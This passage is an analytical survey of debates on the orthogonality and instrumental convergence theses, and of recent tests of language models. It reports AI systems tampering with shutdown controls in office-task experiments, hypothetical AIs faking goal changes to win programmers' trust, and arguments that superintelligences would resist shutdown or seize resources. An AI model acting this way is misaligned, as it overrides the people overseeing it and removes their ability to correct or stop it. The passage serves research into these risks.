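To picture what remains open, Armstrong suggested to Häggström a space in which each point is a possible final goal. A machine that revises its goal over time follows a path through this space, and the path may settle at a point where the machine no longer wants to change its goal. The orthogonality thesis implies that most points could be end points, while the Tall Order implies that there is only one, the goal that objective morality prescribes. There may also be no end points, in which case the machine's goal never settles.

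Reflection could also have a limited number of end points. A participant in the LessWrong discussion gave an example from human ethics in which nationalists who eat meat and universalists who are vegan can perhaps both reflect indefinitely without changing their minds, while universalists who eat meat find that their arguments for eating meat conflict with their arguments against nationalism. This last group would eventually have to give up one of its two views. More intelligence would then rule out some goals but still leave several very different ones.

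In this case, Häggström writes, designers would have less freedom than under the orthogonality thesis but more than under the Tall Order. They would need to find out which end points are good for people and make sure the machine starts from a goal that leads to one of them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes the related point that an opponent of orthogonality need not show that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. A weaker connection between intelligence and goals could still matter a great deal if it made some outcomes much more likely than others.

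### What the Tall Order does to the risk

Häggström concluded that uncertainty about moral realism does not defeat the standard argument. A risk is a nonzero probability of something going wrong, so the argument's conclusion holds unless the Tall Order is certain. *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, also appeals to uncertainty about realism and internalism, given the possible dangers.

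The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose we give moral realism a probability of 50%, cognitivism 80% if realism is true, and internalism 50% if both of the others are true. The probability of the Tall Order is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20%. Suppose also that the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is 20% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. The overall risk is:

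0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 0% = 16%

The possibility that a superintelligence would have to be moral lowers the risk estimate by a fifth. The risk would fall below 1% only if we were more than 95% confident in the Tall Order. That much confidence would be remarkable, since the Tall Order combines three disputed philosophical claims.

A "nonzero" probability could still be one in a billion, which is too small to justify reorganizing AI research. Häggström was aware of this and estimated the risk over the next hundred years at around 10%. He based this estimate on other arguments, which he gave in a 2021 book in Swedish. He also noted that it isn't clear how to assign a probability to a claim about the nature of morality, a kind of claim that standard decision theory may not cover.

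The illustration assumes that a moral superintelligence would be harmless, which may be wrong. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered that the true morality might require maximizing the balance of pleasure over suffering. A machine acting on it would convert all the matter it could into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and human brains are far from the most efficient arrangement. In the 2014 post, Häggström added a bleaker case. If every sentient life contains more suffering than pleasure, the best possible total is zero, and a machine could reach it only by exterminating all sentient beings. He thought people's reports of being mostly happy were weak evidence against this, since evolution might have given them false beliefs about their own happiness.

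If the risk of extinction is 10% even when the Tall Order is true, the overall risk in the illustration rises from 16% to 18%. If objective morality were more dangerous to people than an ordinary machine's goals, the Tall Order would increase the risk.

Bostrom proposed a compromise in which the machine turns everything into hedonium except the Milky Way, which it leaves for people and other animals. Häggström objected that the choice to spare the Milky Way affects only the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies can't excuse it. By the standards of the morality in question, it might mean preferring 10²⁴ thriving beings to 10⁴⁵ happier ones, which would be by far the worst act anyone had ever committed. Still, he admitted that he shared Bostrom's preference for the compromise.

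Müller and Cannon also thought there were some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though it might not involve harming anyone. In that case, they wrote, it would hardly make sense to call extinction a "risk". This objection is partly about terminology. People who want humanity to survive would still have good reason to find out whether a machine is likely to end it, even if the machine had excellent reasons for doing so.

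### Dung on moral knowledge and motivation

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (*Analysis*, 2024), Leonard Dung defends the orthogonality thesis against Müller and Cannon's argument and against Häggström's challenge from moral realism. His answer to Müller and Cannon is close to Häggström's. A superintelligence might be the best in the world at moral reasoning, and even at writing ethics papers, but have no desire to do what it concludes is right. Dung also discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral features is closely connected to learning to respond to other features, so that intelligent systems would normally acquire both abilities. Dung replies that even if Railton is right, his claim is about abilities, while the orthogonality thesis is about goals.

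Moral internalism seems to close this gap. Dung considers a strong version, on which anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks that moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold only a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or on which other motives can outweigh moral ones. Any of these qualifications might exclude a paperclip maximizer.

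Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence moral. He takes strong internalism to be a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and imagines a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice but feels no motivation to follow it. Strong internalists can accept that such a person could exist, but they say that the professor isn't sincerely judging that anything is wrong, and perhaps only uses the word as other people do. They could likewise accept that a machine might announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and would deny only that it had made a genuine moral judgement. Dung observes that this "is not comforting".

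This weakens the case for thinking that all three of Häggström's claims are true, although his argument remains valid because he defined internalism as the claim that moral knowledge compels a sufficiently intelligent agent to act. If an agent must be motivated to make a genuine moral judgement, then a machine without moral motivation can't make one, however intelligent it is, and moral cognitivism is in doubt. If an agent can know the moral truth without being motivated, then internalism is false. The popularity of internalism among philosophers is therefore poor evidence for the Tall Order.

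Dung also offers evidence from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system to maximize a reward they specify. Such systems can become extremely good at obtaining almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing as intended. This shows that great skill at a narrow task is compatible with a silly aim. Dung leaves open whether a system with the broad abilities of a superintelligence could be trained on as wide a range of rewards, and whether the argument applies to systems that learn in other ways.

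### Common sense and the later critics

Another of Häggström's arguments bears on the premise about losing control, which Müller and Cannon took to require general intelligence. People often say that AI is far from general intelligence because it lacks common sense. A well-known example is an automatic camera that was supposed to follow the ball in a football match but kept following a linesman's bald head. Häggström criticized this reasoning in a long abstract on his blog in July 2021 (Häggström 2021) and then in a book chapter, *Artificial General Intelligence and the Common Sense Argument* (Häggström 2022).

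He objected that "common sense" tends to be a label for whatever people still do better than machines. Critics can therefore point to failures of common sense until machines match people at everything. One could equally cite chess, where machines beat people, to show that people lack common sense. He thought it more useful to ask which abilities an AI would need to take power from people, and suggested that skill at building AI and skill with language might matter most.

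As a small-scale example, Häggström described a system that solved puzzles in Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a maze. It reached superhuman ability, apparently without learning that a box pushed into a corner is stuck there for good, which every human player soon notices. He saw no clear argument that taking over the world must be different. The example is suggestive, but it doesn't answer Müller and Cannon's point about stepping outside a problem, because the system never had to step outside the game. It does show that they can't simply assume a dangerous machine would need every human ability, including the ability to reflect on ethics as people do.

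In 2026, critics were still questioning the separation of intelligence and goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario treats intelligence and values as completely separate, a view the paper rejects on evolutionary grounds. But even if evolution joined the two in animals, engineers might still be able to separate them in a machine.

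*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that we can't assume a superintelligence would understand morality or human instructions only crudely. It reports a test in which a language model was asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused and gave the correct moral reasons. This is good evidence that such a system would not misread a request to cure cancer in that way. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want, since a system with harmful goals could give the same answer. The paper acknowledges that such a system might have an incentive to deceive people.

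*Against Coercion* (2026) returns to moral realism and argues that if it is true, a future AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. The paper says only that any rational agent *might* recognize moral laws as binding, but concludes that the AI *will* align with them. The step from "might" to "will" depends on what "genuine moral agent" means. If it means an agent that acts on the moral truths it discovers, the conclusion follows easily, but a paperclip maximizer would not be an agent of that kind.

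## How the debate went on, 2019 to 2026

Häggström's 2019 paper seems to have drawn only a small response. John Danaher interviewed him on the podcast Philosophical Disquisitions in July 2019 and marked the paper "highly recommended" in the show notes. They spent about 26 minutes on the weaknesses of the Omohundro–Bostrom theory and later discussed whether it is difficult to be taken seriously on this topic. Häggström cited the paper in his own later work, mainly for its discussion of odd goals and moral realism. Its treatment of moral realism also drew a published reply from another philosopher. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a 2026 critique of one half of the theory, doesn't list the paper among its references.

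### Why an AI among rivals might change its goal

In the argument for goal integrity, a machine chooses alone. Omohundro had noticed that the result can differ when other agents are watching. For example, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show the change to an opponent, who would then be less likely to attack. The economist James Miller, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Häggström built a general argument on this exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), where "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.

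It may seem that such a change could never pay. If some course of action would lead to more paperclips, a paperclip maximizer could take it without changing its goal. However, the change can itself be part of the best course of action. Suppose a villain has a scanner that reads goals, and threatens to destroy everything the machine values unless it adopts a new one. Nothing the machine does will satisfy him if it keeps its goal. Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an AI would want to change its utility function:

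1. The AI expects to do better, by the standard of its old utility function, if it makes the change.
2. The AI cares how other agents will interact with it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

They regard the first condition as probably both necessary and sufficient, but expect it to hold only where the other two do.

Their simplest example is a negotiation. Two agents must split $100, and both get nothing if they can't agree. One has a utility function that makes it hate getting less than 80%, and the other knows this. The second agent can have $20 or nothing, so it will probably take the $20. The first agent then gets $80, which is a success even by its original goal. But if both agents have this utility function, neither will accept what the other leaves, and both get nothing.

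The value of the trick therefore depends on how many others use it. If two ordinary agents would split the money evenly, and the probability of meeting a hard bargainer is *q*, then a hard bargainer gets 80 × (1 − *q*) dollars on average and an ordinary agent gets 50 × (1 − *q*) + 20 × *q*. The hard bargainer does better as long as *q* is below 60%, so on these assumptions the trick should spread until about 60% of agents use it. Miller and colleagues describe a similar balance between aggressive and passive agents, and give it as one reason why competing AIs might not all end up with the same goal.

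An agent may have other ways to gain the same advantage. In another of the paper's examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and only raid the fields if it can't tell which it faces. An AI that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever this is true, so its silence reveals weakness, and it loses the castle half the time. An AI that can lie suffers only raids, because the attacker won't believe its claims.

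A reader of Häggström's blog suggested a third policy, in which the AI never lies but uses a public randomizer to decide whether to stay silent about a strong castle. If it stays silent half the time when the castle is strong, a silent AI's castle has a two-in-three chance of being weak. If that leaves the attacker uncertain enough to only raid, the castle is never destroyed, and a quarter of the time it isn't attacked at all. An agent that can bind itself to such a policy has less reason to change its goal.

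### Strong and weak orthogonality

Cases like these led Miller and colleagues to distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. Strong orthogonality holds that in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. Weak orthogonality holds only that for more or less any such pair, there are environments in which they are compatible. The authors claim to refute only the strong version, because the pressure to change goals depends on the company an AI keeps:

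| Environment | What happens to the AI's goal |
|---|---|
| The AI is by far the most powerful agent | It need not worry about how others treat it, and weak orthogonality applies |
| A few other agents are powerful enough to matter | It probably changes its goal somewhat, in ways that depend on its intelligence |
| Many comparable AIs compete, and falling slightly behind is fatal | Under certain plausible conditions, it gives up almost all of its original goal for one that helps it survive |

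In the most competitive environment, all the AIs have the same technology and fail to agree on limits. If an AI can gain resources by devoting a little more of its utility function to influencing others, those that don't will die out. The survivors might end up with nearly the same goal, though the paper stresses that this is only a possibility.

They acknowledge that most of their examples could count against either goal integrity or strong orthogonality. They chose orthogonality because whether an AI changes its goal depends on how intelligent it is. This choice is debatable, since a machine that will change its goal, like the one that wants to be stupid, combines high intelligence with its original goal until it rewrites itself.

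Miller and colleagues completed their preprint in January 2020. The version published in the journal *Philosophies* that December has the word "strong" added to its title and a new sentence in its abstract: "Nothing in our analysis weakens arguments concerning the risks of AGI."

The paper opens with a story about a paperclip maximizer of roughly human intelligence that fears its programmers will turn it off. To win their trust, it gives their wishes half the weight in its utility function, and later gives a third of the weight to the flourishing of humanity. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

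But the machine had considered merely pretending to change, and rejected the idea because, at its current intelligence, it was too likely to get caught. A more capable machine might have taken the risk. If people couldn't read its goals at all, a real change would have gained it nothing. The paper also predicts that many AIs will want to convince others that they have changed, whether or not they have. Its claim that the risk remains is therefore reasonable.

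One change of goal can also lead to another that is bad by the standard of the original goal. In the paper, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. A powerful third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They calculate that joining it will produce enough extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer now works against paperclips, although it had good reasons for each change at the time. It could have prevented this by ruling out any later change that was bad for paperclips, but its allies would then have trusted it less.

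### The mountain of paperclips

Häggström gave a more dramatic example in his 2021 book in Swedish, and repeated it in his reply to Müller and Cannon. A more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures a paperclip maximizer, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the paperclip maximizer refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of paperclips as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain, containing 10¹⁷ of them. The paperclip maximizer gives up its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

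This result depends on how the machine makes decisions. Häggström notes that it obeys under both classical theories, since both favour the mountain. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects, and evidential decision theory recommends the act one would be most pleased to learn one had chosen.

The example seems to fail under functional decision theory, a newer and controversial approach. Very roughly, this theory tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output matters, including in other agents' predictions. A blackmailer that can read the machine's code and sees that it would refuse has no reason to threaten it. This works only against blackmailers who respond to such predictions, and a machine facing one that threatens everybody would lose its paperclips. Häggström thought it might be crucial to find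 out which theory is truly rational, since rationality itself seems to be a convergent instrumental goal.

In the same reply, Häggström said he was defending the Omohundro–Bostrom theory, and concluded that superintelligent agents would "rarely or never" revise their final goals outside such special situations. He still had doubts about moral realism, but he supported the theory more than he had in 2019.

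### Convergence without assumptions about goals

Later critics also questioned the convergent goals other than goal integrity. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that Bostrom ran together the claim that a goal such as acquiring resources would help almost any agent and the claim that almost any agent would pursue it. The first can be true without the second. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because they would have to give up too much and might fail.

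Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were random. He assigns a number to each way the world might turn out, representing how much the agent wants it. The numbers are independent and have the same expected value, and each is equally likely to fall above or below it. Given any two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one. But when there are three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the one it most prefers.

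One resulting bias favours acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is then:

σ × √(Σ P(*W*)²)

Here P(*W*) is the probability that the act leads to outcome *W*. The formula gives σ for an act with a certain outcome and σ/2 for an act with four equally likely outcomes, whose high and low values partly cancel out. The certain act is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst one available. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

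Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires, which supports goal integrity. In his example, an agent that keeps its desires can choose between *a* and *b*, while an agent that changes them will certainly choose *a*. Two of the three possible outcomes therefore follow from keeping its desires. If the values of all three come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent keeps its desires with a probability of two thirds.

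Similar reasoning produces a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent sees ten prizes in a known order, one each day, and can take only one. It will take the first only if it wants that one most, which has a one-in-ten chance of being true. But this bias isn't the same as a desire to survive. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. The bias makes the agent more likely to play Russian roulette, since only that option can lead to further choices.

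Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources, and concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. This counts strongly against the view that convergence follows from rationality alone. It is less damaging to Omohundro's examples, because Gallow's result concerns agents with random desires, which may love one future and hate another that is almost identical. A paperclip maximizer's desires are much more structured. It always prefers more paperclips, and steel and energy help it make them. The disagreement therefore depends on whether real AI systems would have open-ended goals of this kind, which Gallow thinks will take empirical work to find out.

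### How much power an agent would seek

Even an agent that wants resources may not want enough of them to endanger humanity. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a very strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. On this version, a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

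A common argument for the strong version is that AI systems will be misaligned, that is, have goals people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that this definition is too broad, since it would include a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. He accepts that training can go wrong. For instance, one agent that had learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and collected them while ignoring the chests. But he thinks such failures in simple systems are far from indifference to the fate of humanity, and that broader training makes them less likely.

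Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. In a simple example, an agent can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms, each with several states to move between. The agent gives every state a value, and these values can be shuffled among the states. At least as many shuffles favour entering a room as favour shutting down, because the rooms contain more states that could receive a high value. Turner and colleagues inferred that agents would tend to avoid shutdown, and conjectured that they would gather resources at the expense of others.

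Thorstad first objects that avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity, and that the step from one to the other is only a conjecture. He then imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose Dreamland, so the danger would be easy to solve. If a sensible agent would instead see that Dreamland is much the same as being shut down, then counting states is not a good way to predict its behaviour.

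He also objects that shuffled values are a poor guide to the values an agent actually has. Someone who could help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these acts would favour a crime, but it isn't luck that a decent person helps her.

These are good objections to using the theorem as evidence of catastrophe. But Thorstad's own optimism depends on training that gives AI systems decent values as well as an understanding of them, and many of his opponents doubt that training will do this. His opponents may also not need a claim as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Joe Carlsmith's version of their argument, which Thorstad examines, includes the premise that *some* misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways. One sufficiently powerful system could be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if most others were harmless.

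Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the thesis in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare convergent goals to refuelling, which almost all drivers have to do at some point, wherever they are going. They expect a superintelligence to have anything from a hundred to ten million strange preferences, and they think keeping humans alive, happy and free would not be the best way to satisfy any of them. Some of these preferences would have no natural limit, so more resources would always help. The superintelligence would also have a reason to act early to stop people from building a rival, which might destroy it or force it to share the universe.

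Yudkowsky and Soares do not mention Gallow or Thorstad, but their assumptions suggest how they would answer. Drivers stop refuelling when the tank is full, but a machine with a preference without limits would have no such point at which to stop. If a machine had even a few such preferences and didn't care about people, Thorstad's comparison with a person who won't rob banks would not apply. The argument therefore depends mostly on their claim that current methods can produce an enormous variety of goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape. Yudkowsky and Soares write that convergent strategies help with "almost" any goal, and agree that a superintelligence that cares deeply about humans is possible.

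### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to test language models for convergent goals, but it is hard to tell why a model behaves as it does. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation that put models in artificial crises and explicitly gave them goals. It finds that their evidence cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler behaviour that the scenarios trigger.

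Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid this problem with realistic, low-stakes office work. They gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model had to save the results of a training run before a cost-control system ended the run. The model could save a copy or ask for an extension, or it could take the shortcut of tampering with the shutdown controls. The researchers created eight versions of each task, varying, for example, whether the rules allowed the shortcut, how much was at stake and whether the official procedure worked. Each model attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs in all.

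The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these. When the official route was blocked, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

This is roughly what one would expect from an agent that breaks rules when it needs to, and it is better evidence of instrumental behaviour than a dramatic story about imminent replacement. But a model that had only learned to finish its tasks might do the same, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. The low overall rate is also weak evidence against a theory about superintelligence, because a model completing an office task may have no final goal to protect.

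Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, asked whether training a model to achieve goals makes it talk more like the agents in the theory. They studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model with saved versions available from many stages of training. The last part of its training rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. They gave 16 versions of the model the same 76 prompts, on subjects such as evading shutdown and making copies of itself, and used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each answer expressed convergent reasoning.

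The rate was 25.0% before the model learned from people's preferences between answers and 38.2% afterwards. It reached 46.1% early in training with checkable rewards, then fell to 11.8% by the end. This counts against the idea that more reward training always produces more of this behaviour.

The exact figures are less reliable. A second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only about 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The researchers also capped answers at 1,024 tokens (roughly, word fragments), so if the later versions reasoned at greater length, some of the fall could come from answers cut off before reaching a decision. The study measured what the model wrote about imaginary situations, so a low score at the end of training doesn't show how a much more capable agent would act if its goal were really at stake.
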